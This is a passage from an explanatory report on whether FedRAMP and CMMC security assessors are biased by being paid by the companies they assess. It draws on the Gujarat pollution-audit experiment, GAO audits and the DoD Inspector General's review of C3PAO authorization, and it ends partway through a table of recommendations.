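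A Type non-A firm has more freedom than a Type A firm. It must separate inspection from its other work, and the same person generally may not both design and inspect an item, though a scheme's rules can allow this.

None of these conditions concerns who pays for the inspection. The new edition defines the client as whoever requests the inspection, and inspection bodies are to ask their clients for feedback. Type A does rule out contracts that give another company control or authority over the inspection body. An ordinary fee contract doesn't seem to give a client that control, but a client that supplied most of a small firm's income might have similar power in practice.

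The standard's general rules also prohibit a firm from letting commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality and from paying its staff in a way that influences results. A 3PAO therefore can't give its assessors a bonus for every pass, but its staff know that it can still lose the client after a failure.

The rule on staff pay is easier for an accreditor to check than the rule on commercial pressure. ILAC advises firms to record threats to their impartiality and how they responded, and A2LA includes ILAC's guidance in its requirements for 3PAOs. A2LA also asks a firm that uses assessment tools it owns or developed to document why it remains impartial, according to MeriTalk's *A2LA Updates FedRAMP Requirements Policy*. But ILAC cautions that a firm can have the right policies and still lack the integrity they describe. If an assessor marks a borderline requirement as met because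 the client has been complaining, the file will probably show only that the requirement was met.

### An invented example of the incentive

The figures in this example are invented. A 3PAO makes a profit of $60,000 a year from one cloud provider. The chance that the provider will keep the 3PAO for another four years is 50 percent if it writes a strict report and 90 percent if it writes a lenient one.

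Four more years are worth $240,000, so leniency is worth 40 percent of that, or $96,000, on average. Suppose FedRAMP revokes the firm's recognition if it catches the firm being lenient, and the firm then loses $3 million in future profits from all its clients. Leniency pays as long as the chance of being caught is below 3.2 percent ($96,000 divided by $3 million).

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

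| Change to the example | Chance of being caught above which leniency stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| The firm also saves $30,000 by testing less | 4.2% |
| The firm is small and has only $400,000 to lose | 24% |
| The only penalty is a corrective action plan that costs $80,000 | Leniency pays even if FedRAMP always catches it |
| FedRAMP assigns the assessor at a fixed fee, but the firm still saves $30,000 by testing less | 1% |

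A large firm with many clients has more to lose from one bad report than a small firm does, so its size gives it some protection against pressure from any single client. If the provider can no longer choose its assessor, as in the last row, the assessor has nothing to gain from pleasing the provider but can still increase its profit by doing less work, so someone would have to check for that too.

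Few assessors would deliberately calculate this. Bias probably enters through close calls, such as whether a repair plan shows enough progress to count a requirement as met. Some psychologists doubt that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can stay impartial, even if they try.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the client loses control over the auditor. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited the factory in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

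On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed qualifications in several technical fields and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

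The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment plants, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
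- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Half of these re-checks took place within 10 days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports in both groups with what was actually coming out of the plants.

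Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. They placed many of the false readings just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. Auditors in the treatment group were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report compliance, a drop of about 80 percent. Their readings were still somewhat too low on average, but the gap between their readings and the re-checks shrank by 50 to 70 percent.

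About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the treatment plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The improvement held within these firms, which reported more truthfully when the factory had no say in hiring or paying them, even though their certification was the same. The bias would therefore be hard to explain by a few dishonest firms, or to fix by screening firms more carefully.

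The main weakness for anyone who wants to copy the reform is that the researchers introduced all its parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some nonexperimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but they also argued that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without re-checks might only add to an auditor's profit, and re-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

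### What carries over to cybersecurity

Gujarat's old system resembled FedRAMP and CMMC in the most important respect, and in some ways its rules were stricter.

| | FedRAMP | CMMC Level 2 | Gujarat, old system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | Cloud provider | Contractor | Factory |
| Renewal of the assessor's approval | Review every year, full reassessment every two | DIBCAC assessment every three years | Every two years |
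| Limit on consecutive years with one client | None in the recognition rules | None in the rule's list of C3PAO duties | Three years |
| Limit on workload | None in the recognition rules | None in the rule's list of C3PAO duties | 15 plants per team a year |

Regular recertification and forced rotation didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so accreditation checks alone give little assurance that FedRAMP and CMMC assessors will be. Unannounced re-tests of a random sample of assessed companies were a central part of Gujarat's reform, but neither FedRAMP's recognition rules nor the list of C3PAO duties provides for them.

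The effect may be a different size in FedRAMP and CMMC, so Gujarat's 29 percent rate of false findings shouldn't be applied to them. The Gujarat regulator hardly used the audit reports because it didn't trust them, and its review was mostly a formality. Agencies read 3PAO reports and sometimes send them back. American assessors may also have more valuable businesses to protect than auditors who sold reports for a few hundred dollars, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

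On the other hand, a false finding is probably harder to catch in cybersecurity than in pollution testing, where a second team can measure at the same outlet with the same equipment. A second assessor can re-test some security controls, for instance by trying to log in without the second factor. But whether a company's plan for handling a break-in is adequate is partly a matter of judgment, and the system may have changed since the first assessment. An assessor who was too lenient can often plausibly say that the finding was reasonable at the time.

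A contractor that fails a required CMMC assessment can't win the contract, so it may push its assessor harder for a passing result than a factory that expects a warning letter would.

### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit ratings are closer to security assessments in one way, because they also depend on judgment. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay. Duflo and colleagues summarize two studies of whether this arrangement biases the ratings.

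Strobl and Xia compared the credit ratings that an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. FedRAMP raises a similar concern about repeat business, since a large provider may have many services to assess every year. But the study was not a randomized experiment, so something else could explain part of the pattern. For example, an agency that does a lot of business with a company may know more about it.

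Griffin and Tang studied one credit rating agency's ratings of complex securities built from pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgments than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that distance from the client can improve accuracy even within one firm.

CMMC's internal review by an assessor from outside the team is based on a similar idea. The credit-rating result is some reason to expect this to help, as long as the reviewer is willing to overrule colleagues. But the reviewer's employer still depends on the same client, and the reviewer mostly sees the evidence the team chose to collect.

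### The case for client payment

The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the payment model "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who behave ethically and do what their contracts require. This is hard to dispute because it covers only auditors who wouldn't let a fee change a finding. It doesn't address how many auditors behave ethically under pressure, or how FedRAMP would know. In Gujarat, the same firms met ethical expectations under one arrangement but often failed to under the other.

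FedRAMP has also acted as though assessors were reluctant to criticize their clients. According to ProPublica, it encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about concerns they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in official reports, and the assessors of GCC High did so in 2020. Assessors would have had little use for this private channel if they had no reason to fear their clients. The General Services Administration didn't answer ProPublica's questions about the practice, but said that the correct process is to report such problems formally as findings so that the provider can fix them.

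Reputation is one argument for the current model, in which companies choose and pay their own assessors. If a 3PAO becomes known for missing serious faults, agencies may question all its reports, which would make it less useful to providers. Some providers also want a tough assessor, since a break-in could cost them more than a failed assessment. These incentives probably work best for large providers with a brand to protect. A small contractor that needs a certificate before its next bid may care more about passing quickly. The agencies and Pentagon officials who would most value a strict assessor don't choose the assessor.

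Accreditation is another safeguard because a firm can lose it. FedRAMP will not restore a firm's recognition after a second revocation. This raises the penalty for being caught but does little to raise the chance of being caught, which depends on someone checking the firm's work.

Government review is supposed to check the assessors' work. In CMMC, under the rule in the eCFR, the doubts that can lead to a DIBCAC reassessment may come from the Cyber AB, a C3PAO or anyone who knows how the company handles its security. An employee who knows that the assessor missed something could therefore prompt a reassessment, but this depends on someone with inside knowledge being willing to speak up. In FedRAMP, agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews, according to ProPublica, and agencies told GAO that they lacked the money and people to sponsor authorizations.

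That shortage is also the best practical argument for letting companies pay. ProPublica puts FedRAMP's annual budget at $10 million and its staff at roughly two dozen, so it could hardly hire its own assessors for every cloud service. When companies pay, the supply of assessors can grow with demand, and the cost falls on the companies that profit from federal sales. A provider with unusual technology can also look for a firm that understands it.

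But a company could keep paying for its assessment without choosing the assessor. A program could charge every company a set fee and pay assessors from a common pool, as researchers did in Gujarat, although they raised the pool's money themselves. The program would have to set fees that covered the cost of testing and match assessors to systems they understood, which is harder for cloud services than for factory chimneys. Cloud providers have complained to GAO about a lack of consistency among 3PAOs. Random assignment could give a provider a stricter assessor than its competitor got, but under the current system the same inconsistency gives providers a reason to shop around.

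Random re-checks would be a smaller change, since companies could keep choosing their assessors. The invented example suggests that the strength of re-checks depends on the firm, although Duflo and colleagues thought they would be weak on their own. Suppose a program re-tests 20 percent of assessments, detects leniency in half of the lenient ones and revokes recognition in half of the cases it detects. Each lenient assessment then carries a 5 percent chance of losing recognition, which is enough to deter the large firm but far too little to deter the small one. CMMC is better placed than FedRAMP to try this, because DIBCAC's government assessors already carry out the same Level 2 assessment on the C3PAOs themselves.

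## What have government audits found about FedRAMP assessments?

GAO published large audits of FedRAMP in 2019 and 2024, and the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA) once planned an audit of how assessors get their accreditation. None of this work shows how often 3PAOs get their findings wrong, because the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed people but didn't re-test any cloud service. The 2019 audit found that only 3 of 10 security assessment reports fully summarized the tests, but those were federal agencies' reports on their own share of the security work, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of 3PAOs' reports.

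### What GAO examined in 2019

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) surveyed the 24 largest agencies and 83 cloud providers, 47 of which answered. It also closely examined 10 systems that belonged to four agencies and ran on cloud services approved through FedRAMP: five at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), two each at GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and one at the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). GAO cautioned that the results don't generalize to other agencies.

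For each system, the auditors collected the security plan, the security assessment report, the plan for fixing weaknesses, the authorization letters, and the list that divides security duties between the agency and the provider. They picked 24 of the 97 controls that FedRAMP calls for re-testing at least once a year, and checked whether the agency had documented the ones it was responsible for. A second analyst had to confirm each conclusion.

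| What GAO looked for | HHS | GSA | EPA | USAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of who is responsible for each control | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Required information in security plans | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Summaries of control tests in security assessment reports | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Required information in plans for fixing weaknesses | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
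| Authorization letters written and sent to FedRAMP | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial |

A "partial" rating on test summaries could mean a small gap or a large one. HHS left out the results for three controls on one system and six on another. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, left out the results for 17 on one system, the largest gap that GAO quantified. HHS and GSA also had one complete report each. USAID's full rating was based on a single system.

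### Whose reports were incomplete

A cloud provider and the agency using its service split the security work. The provider might offer multi-factor authentication, while the agency has to switch it on for its own staff. A 3PAO tests the provider's share and writes a security assessment report. The agency assesses its own share and records the results in a separate report with the same name. GAO's count of 3 out of 10 covers the agencies' reports.

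Only one dispute over these reports directly involved a 3PAO's work. EPA objected to GAO's finding, saying that EPA had used a FedRAMP-certified assessor and that the assessor had fully documented the test results. GAO replied that a critical control had failed an earlier test, and that nothing EPA provided summarized how the agency had tested the repair. GAO's reply doesn't show whether the assessor skipped the re-test or someone did it without documenting it. The reply also concerns only one control on one system.

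GAO attributed the gaps partly to unclear guidance on who had to do what. Agencies gave other reasons, including that they couldn't document a provider's share of a control because the information was proprietary.

A test may have been run even if its summary is missing, and a complete summary may describe a poor test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of HHS, complained that GAO had focused too narrowly on paperwork. GAO disagreed and said its review had covered security practices that federal law requires. But GAO relied on document reviews, surveys and interviews, so it couldn't have caught a control that was properly documented but failed in practice.

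The audit found gaps in agencies' own test records, so these agencies may not have read 3PAO reports as critically as they are supposed to. They also often failed to tell FedRAMP which cloud services they used. FedRAMP received an authorization letter for the cloud service behind only 3 of the 10 systems, and it relies on those letters to know whom to warn if a provider has a break-in or loses its authorization.

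### What agencies thought of the assessors

In the 2019 survey, 22 of the 23 agencies that answered the question called 3PAO assessments beneficial (10 very, 11 moderately and one slightly). Officials said a trusted assessor's work made their own reviews easier and let them authorize services faster.

This is weak evidence that the assessments were accurate. Agencies valued the assessments largely because they let agencies do less checking themselves, and agencies that check less are less likely to notice mistakes. The Office of Management and Budget similarly argued that the surveys captured perceptions, not whether FedRAMP was meeting its objectives. GAO replied that it had designed the surveys to collect participants' views.

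Officials were less positive about the full packages of security documents. They told GAO that the packages and the reviews behind them varied enough in quality that some agencies had to do additional work. Access was also a problem, because an agency had 30 days to look at a package before it had to ask for more time, and download restrictions made it hard to use automated tools on the contents.

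### What cloud providers told GAO in 2024

For its January 2024 audit, GAO sent questionnaires to six agencies and 13 cloud providers, including three small businesses. The agencies were HHS, the Departments of Homeland Security, Labor, the Treasury and Veterans Affairs (VA), and the Small Business Administration (SBA). GAO randomly selected eight of the providers from those with recent authorizations and chose the other five because agencies used their services most. Two of the 13 providers did not respond.

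Three providers reported trouble with 3PAOs. Two said assessors didn't always understand the FedRAMP process and interpreted its requirements inconsistently. One added that a 3PAO's interpretation could raise the provider's costs significantly. Another said it was hard to find a 3PAO that "aligned with their priorities and budget".

Three complaints from 11 providers can't establish a rate for the whole program, and they are probably skewed, because providers have much more reason to complain about assessors who demand too much than about those who demand too little. Still, if two assessors read the same requirement differently, at least one is probably stricter or laxer than FedRAMP intended. The remark about priorities and budget may just mean that a small company needed an affordable firm, but a provider looking for an easy assessor could describe its search the same way.

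The audit also gives a rare figure for what an assessor costs, the roughly $367,000 that one provider reported paying its 3PAO. That provider was one of eight that reported spending between $300,000 and $3.7 million each on their authorizations, about $12.4 million in total. Most of the eight combined the 3PAO's fee with other expenses. One small business, which also counted its staff, contractors and technical upgrades, reported a total of $3 million.

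Agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring a service varied even more. SBA estimated about $18,000 per service and VA about $380,000. Several agencies multiplied average hours by average pay, so the figures can't show how much of the difference comes from reading the 3PAO's report more carefully.

None of GAO's three recommendations in 2024 concerned 3PAOs. GAO asked the Office of Management and Budget to finish its new FedRAMP guidance and have agencies track their costs consistently, and it asked GSA to plan guidance on encryption requirements. GAO noted that FedRAMP was already taking steps to address the complaints about assessors. FedRAMP had updated its required 3PAO training in August 2023, including on how to document evidence, and planned to start checking in October 2023 whether firms staffed assessments with qualified people.

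Neither accreditation nor these two steps would reveal a wrong finding by a qualified team. FedRAMP continued to complain about poor testing in fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023, though the new training had barely had time to make a difference.

### What became of the recommendations

GAO made 25 recommendations in 2019, and its tracking page, with updates to March 2024, lists 20 as implemented. These include all five that told agencies to complete the test summaries in their security assessment reports. It took them until fiscal year 2022 or 2023 to do so, by which time one of the HHS systems had shut down. GAO listed these five as open:

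- The Office of Management and Budget should monitor whether agencies use FedRAMP and hold them accountable if they don't.
- FedRAMP should automate more of its continuous monitoring, meaning the checks that go on after a service is approved.
- EPA should complete its list of fixes, write a missing authorization letter and require staff to send such letters to FedRAMP (three recommendations).

EPA's three were open because GAO was still waiting for documents, so some of them may have closed since.

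All three recommendations from 2024 are closed. The Office of Management and Budget resolved two by issuing new FedRAMP guidance in July 2024, and GSA resolved the third by publishing its encryption policy in January 2025. GAO accepted that the July guidance addressed the challenges agencies and providers had raised, and cited automation as an example of an improvement. Automation may speed up reviews, but it doesn't obviously make 3PAOs interpret requirements the same way.

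### The audit of accreditation that changed course

The GSA Office of Inspector General came closest to auditing how third-party assessors are authorized and accredited. Its *Audit of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2019) began as a review of that process, but during preliminary work the auditors decided there were risks in FedRAMP's program office and examined its mission and goals instead.

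The auditors found that FedRAMP's mission statement was a list of directives and that many of its objectives were too vague to measure. Its objectives included increasing the number of authorized services and completing every authorization within six months, but it had no objective for its goal of maintaining "internal quality controls." An official told the auditors that FedRAMP was under outside pressure to move faster while keeping up its standards.

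The inspector general made three recommendations, all about rewriting and aligning these statements. GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2023) concluded that GSA had carried them out and that no further action was necessary. The audit closed without answering its original question, and the office doesn't appear to have published an audit of 3PAO accreditation since.

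### Audits in 2025 and 2026

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published in June, is the newest related audit. It covers eight cloud systems, two each at the State Department, the Department of Transportation, VA and SBA. GAO checked whether the agencies monitored the systems continuously, had procedures for responding to break-ins and had agreements that held providers to measurable standards. GAO didn't evaluate 3PAOs, but it did check whether agencies read what providers send them after the initial assessment.

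Agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems. State and SBA each had one system for which they couldn't show that they had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports. VA reviewed the reports for both of its systems but had no evidence that it collected and reviewed audit logs, the records of who did what on a system. Transportation met every standard for both of its systems. GAO made 12 recommendations to the other three agencies.

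An earlier GAO audit, from 2023, checked 15 cloud systems at four other agencies against six recommended practices and made 35 recommendations. None of the four agencies had fully adopted every practice, and nine recommendations were still open in April 2026. According to GAO, the council that represents federal inspectors general published a cloud security guide in March 2026, based on 35 audit reports from 2014 to 2024. Its advice to agencies includes improving continuous monitoring and overseeing providers more closely.

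These audits bear on 3PAOs indirectly. Continuous monitoring can help an agency notice that a service is weaker than it appeared in the 3PAO's report. If nobody at the agency reads the monthly reports, an assessor's mistake could go unnoticed until at least the next annual assessment, which the same firm may conduct.

### Who re-checks a 3PAO's work now

FedRAMP used to have a Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, that could provisionally approve a service for use across the government. Before the board approved a service, its technical staff reviewed the security package in depth and questioned the provider and the 3PAO. FedRAMP and the board also analyzed raw vulnerability scan data for the services the board had approved. Agency officials told GAO in 2019 that the board took longer than agencies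 did but seemed to review packages in more detail.

The 2022 law that put FedRAMP into statute created a new board to replace the Joint Authorization Board. GAO's list of the new board's duties includes setting security requirements and sharing best practices, but not reviewing individual packages.

That leaves the sponsoring agency, FedRAMP and A2LA to check a 3PAO's work, and none of them routinely repeats its tests on the running service. FedRAMP can penalize a firm only if it learns that an assessment was bad, and it sometimes relies on the assessors themselves to speak up, as they did about Microsoft's GCC High.

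FedRAMP also has few people for the job. Its acting director told GAO for the 2024 audit that the program had recently hired more staff to help with reviews. Cuts have since left it with about two dozen employees, according to ProPublica. In August, Robles (2026) reported in *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles* that GSA also planned to bring back FedRAMP's director amid a string of personnel changes. The workload will probably grow, since FedRAMP expects more companies to follow Perplexity through the new 20x process, according to Will.

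GSA told ProPublica that assessors should report problems formally, but this works only for problems that an assessor has found and is willing to write down. For other problems, GSA is relying mainly on automation. Under 20x, cloud services must continually produce security measurements that software can review. GAO reports that GSA expects this to cut authorization times by up to half. FedRAMP plans to finish its pilots by March 2027, and agencies are to switch to the new kind of authorization by September 2027.

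Automated review could help a small staff a great deal, because software can check every service every day. But the measurements come from the provider's own systems, so a server missing from the provider's inventory will probably be missing from the data too. GSA has also moved slowly toward automated review. It reported in 2021 that it had helped develop a machine-readable format for security documents, but in July 2023 GAO was still waiting for it to finish the related guidance.

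### The missing error rate

Nobody appears to have independently repeated a sample of 3PAO assessments and published the results, and none of the GAO or GSA audits attempted this. FedRAMP therefore has no figure comparable to Gujarat's rate of false findings. The true rate for 3PAOs could be far lower than Gujarat's or higher than anyone at FedRAMP suspects.

Cost is one likely reason. Suppose a full repeat costs $367,000, the only 3PAO bill GAO reported, and that 10 percent of assessments contain a serious error that a repeat would always catch.

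| Assessments repeated | Cost | Chance of finding no bad assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.8 million | 59% |
| 15 | $5.5 million | 21% |
| 30 | $11.0 million | 4% |

FedRAMP would learn very little from a sample of five assessments. A sample of 30 would probably reveal at least one bad assessment, but it would cost more than the program's annual budget of $10 million and give only a rough estimate of the error rate. FedRAMP had 300 authorized services in April 2023, so 30 would have been a tenth of them.

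Re-testing a few controls at many services, like the spot checks in Gujarat, would be far cheaper. FedRAMP could pick controls that either work or don't, such as multi-factor authentication, and re-test them soon after the 3PAO leaves, before the system has changed much. This would show how often assessors report that a control works when it doesn't, though not how well they handle questions of judgment.

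## What did the Pentagon's inspector general find about CMMC assessors?

In January 2025, the DoD Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon had not made sure C3PAOs met every requirement before letting them certify defense contractors. The Cyber AB had approved firms without properly checking their staff. DIBCAC, the Pentagon's team of assessors, had passed two candidate firms that the inspector general thought should have failed. The Pentagon conceded one case and disputed the other.

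The inspector general's staff sat in on DIBCAC assessments of candidate C3PAOs, but they didn't test any C3PAO's assessment of a defense contractor. GAO's auditors didn't sit in on assessments in their work on FedRAMP.

### What the auditors examined

The auditors worked from September 2023 to September 2024. They took the list of 48 authorized C3PAOs from the Cyber AB's online marketplace, gave each firm a random number and picked the 11 with the highest numbers. They read those firms' application packages and interviewed officials at the Cyber AB, the CMMC office and DIBCAC. The inspector general calls the sample nonstatistical and doesn't apply the results to the other 37 firms. But because the firms were chosen at random, there is no obvious reason to think these 11 were worse than the rest.

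The auditors also planned to observe all four assessments of candidate firms that DIBCAC had scheduled for January to March 2024. One did not go ahead because DIBCAC thought the candidate had misinterpreted the requirements and wasn't ready. At the other three firms, the auditors read the security policies, took part in the interviews and reached their own conclusion on each of the 110 requirements. They had attended DIBCAC's training for assessors to learn how it judges the requirements.

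### Missing agreements and uncertified quality leads

The 11 firms had met 10 of the 12 requirements for authorization. The problems were with the other two, the signed agreement and the certified staff.

| Fault | Firms affected, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| No signed agreement and code of conduct on file | 2 |
| No check that the quality control lead held the right certification | 4 |
| Inadequate proof that the certified assessor worked there | 7 |
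| Inadequate proof that the quality control lead worked there | 10 |
| At least one of the two kinds of inadequate proof of employment | 11 |

The Cyber AB's chief executive said the two missing agreements might have disappeared in June 2022, when the organization moved to a new computer system. It had since shut down the old system, so nobody could search it. The firms may have signed the agreements, but the Cyber AB couldn't show that they had.

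The code of conduct requires C3PAOs to avoid conflicts of interest, report complete results and report violations of the code. A firm that breaks it can lose its authorization, but according to the inspector general, the Cyber AB could not enforce that penalty without a signed copy of the code. A missing signature is therefore more serious than an ordinary filing error, because the threat of losing authorization is one of the few things that counter the pressure to please clients.

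The quality control lead observed the assessment team and checked that its work was accurate and complete. The chief executive said the Cyber AB hadn't strictly enforced the certification requirement because it didn't believe these leads needed technical skills. The CMMC office said it had told the Cyber AB about the requirement, but only orally. A lead without technical training could notice a blank field in a report but would have more trouble noticing that an assessor had misread a requirement, which is the kind of mistake the auditors later found at DIBCAC.

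### Checking employment by email address

A candidate C3PAO could employ its certified assessor and quality control lead or hire them under contract. For contractors, the Cyber AB read the contract terms to confirm that the person would lead or oversee assessments, and the auditors accepted this check. For employees, the Cyber AB asked for a business email address and counted the person as a valid employee if the address followed the firm's usual pattern.

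A firm could pass the email check without having an assessor. If a certified assessor leaves and the system administrator forgets to delete her email account, the firm could still list her when it applies for authorization, because her address follows the pattern and still works. An address also can't show someone's job, since a salesperson's would look the same. And the firm creates the addresses itself, so a dishonest firm could make one for anybody.

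The auditors don't report any firm that lacked the people it had listed. They found the listed names on the Cyber AB's marketplace or its roster of provisional assessors, so these were real people the Cyber AB recognized. But the Cyber AB lacked good evidence of where they worked and what they did there. The inspector general recommended asking for employment records, which would be an inexpensive fix.

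### Two disputed passes

Under one of the 110 requirements, a company must disable accounts after a defined period of inactivity. An inactive account is useful to an intruder because its owner no longer checks it and won't notice a strange login. The requirement covers both individual accounts and group accounts, which several people share with one password.

DIBCAC marked this requirement as met at all three firms. The auditors disagreed about two of them.

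| | Candidate One | Candidate Two |
|---|---|---|
| What the security plan said | Administrators regularly monitor and disable unused accounts | User accounts go inactive after 90 days without use |
| What the auditors found missing | A defined period | Any process for group accounts |
| Why DIBCAC's assessors passed it | The firm had two employees and would probably never need to disable either account | They had long treated group accounts as a prohibited practice |
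| The inspector general's objection | The requirement applies to firms of any size, and this one could hire more people | Neither NIST's standard nor Pentagon guidance prohibits group accounts |
| The Pentagon's final position | The firm should have failed this requirement | The pass was correct |

Because candidates can't miss a single requirement, both firms would have failed if the inspector general is right.

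The Defense Contract Management Agency, DIBCAC's parent agency, conceded for the Pentagon that Candidate One's missing policy should have decided the matter, though it noted that DIBCAC had seen no inactive accounts at the firm. The immediate danger was probably small, since two people would notice if one of them left. But the firm was about to judge whether other companies had defined an inactivity period, and it hadn't defined one itself.

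Candidate Two's case is harder. The agency replied that the firm used a Google Cloud environment, which has no built-in group accounts, only "groups" of individual accounts that each have their own login. Employees could still share the password to an ordinary account, but the agency said this would break Google's terms of service. It added that neither DIBCAC nor the auditors had seen any group accounts.

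If the firm really had no shared logins, the missing process would have had nothing to cover, and a pass was defensible. But a license term doesn't prevent two people from sharing a password. The inspector general also noted that the agency hadn't raised this argument during the audit or supplied the terms of service. At the time, DIBCAC's team chief had instead said that group accounts weren't allowed at all. No such rule existed, so the assessors seem to have passed the firm for the wrong reason, even if the result was right.

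That rule could do more harm elsewhere. Suppose every shift at a factory uses the same terminal with one shared password, and the account stays active after the production line closes. An assessor who believes group accounts are prohibited may not ask what happens to old ones.

### How consistent the expert assessors were

DIBCAC and the auditors agreed on 328 of the 330 decisions in three assessments of 110 requirements each, or more than 99 percent. The two disagreements would still have changed the overall result for two of the three firms.

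This can happen because an all-or-nothing assessment involves 110 decisions, any of which can be wrong. Suppose assessors wrongly mark a requirement as met once in every 330 decisions, the rate the Pentagon conceded, and that mistakes are independent. About 28 percent of assessments would then contain at least one wrong "met" (1 minus 329/330 to the 110th power). At the inspector general's count of two in 330, about 49 percent would. Three assessments are far too few to estimate the real rate, but assessors can be right almost every time and still often pass a firm that should fail. The risk is lower for contractors, who can miss some requirements and still pass.

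The mistakes also don't look independent. Both concerned the same requirement, and both times DIBCAC's assessors said the firm had met the requirement's "intent". They seem to have asked whether the firm was safe in practice, while the auditors asked whether it had done what the text required. The assessors' question may make more sense for a firm with two employees, but a firm's result then depends on which kind of assessor it gets. Another assessor could fail a similar firm for not specifying a number of days.

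The test was easy in some respects. The auditors watched the same demonstrations and heard the same interviews as DIBCAC, so they could disagree only about how to judge the evidence. Two teams visiting separately might have examined different accounts or asked different questions, and would probably have disagreed more often. DIBCAC's assessors also knew that auditors were watching.

DIBCAC's assessors work for the government, so they had no paying client here and lose nothing when a candidate fails. Changing who pays C3PAOs therefore wouldn't remove every lenient mistake, because some come from reading the requirements differently. Private assessors work with the same requirements, so there is little reason to expect them to be more consistent than DIBCAC.

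The Cyber AB (2026) has more or less acknowledged the problem. In an August letter to the Pentagon, it supported changes that would reduce "inconsistent conformity interpretations", though it didn't say how common these were or who was responsible. It also said that, while preparing for its own DIBCAC assessment, it was strongly advised to use particular wording and formats in its documents to pass. That could reflect cautious advisers more than strict assessors. Even so, it contrasts oddly with the case of Candidate One, which passed without a number that the requirement plainly calls for.

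The Cyber AB also has an advisory council of people from C3PAOs, and says the council may help draft guidelines on assessment methods. The members presumably know which requirements assessors argue about. They also work for firms that would have to follow the guidelines, so they may prefer ones that make assessments quicker.

### Three complaints to the hotline

After the inspector general announced the audit, the Pentagon's hotline for reporting wrongdoing received three complaints about the program. The auditors substantiated two of them, but in both cases later changes had made a recommendation unnecessary.

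The first complaint came from a December 2022 assessment in which DIBCAC found that a candidate C3PAO failed 23 of the 110 requirements. According to the complaint, DIBCAC didn't provide its guidelines beforehand, review all the firm's documents, explain its findings or set up a way to appeal. The auditors rejected most of this. DIBCAC had sent a link to the guidelines 104 days before the assessment, and it explained each failure in its final results. For example, the firm failed the requirement to fix vulnerabilities in line with its risk assessments because it had never done a risk assessment.

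The complaint was right that DIBCAC had no formal appeals process. DIBCAC improvised one when the firm asked, but the firm sent only a list of disputed results without supporting documents, and DIBCAC upheld its own findings. It adopted a formal process in November 2023. This case and that of the candidate DIBCAC considered unready in 2024 are some evidence that it doesn't approve candidates without scrutiny.

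The second complaint, that the Cyber AB had missed its contractual deadline of April 30, 2023, for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17011, was correct. In November 2023 the Pentagon changed the contract to set a later deadline tied to the new version of CMMC. The inspector general then considered the Cyber AB compliant, although the change alone hadn't brought it any closer to meeting the standard.

The third complaint was that DIBCAC had told a candidate to download its cloud provider's government security package, which reviewers may store only on government equipment. The auditors found no evidence of this. DIBCAC had asked which requirements the cloud provider was responsible for and pointed the candidate to a list of frequently asked questions with sample templates.

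### The ten recommendations

The inspector general blamed the faults on the lack of any quality check on the whole authorization process. The CIO's office preferred to rely on ISO/IEC 17011 and said it oversaw the Cyber AB's contract, but the auditors couldn't confirm this oversight. The CMMC office told the auditors it didn't review the Cyber AB's authorization records for accuracy and completeness, although the contract gave the Pentagon access to those records.

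The Pentagon partly agreed with all ten recommendations. In the table, "resolved" means the Pentagon had proposed an acceptable fix but hadn't yet proved it had carried out the fix.

| Recommendation | The Pentagon's reply | January 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
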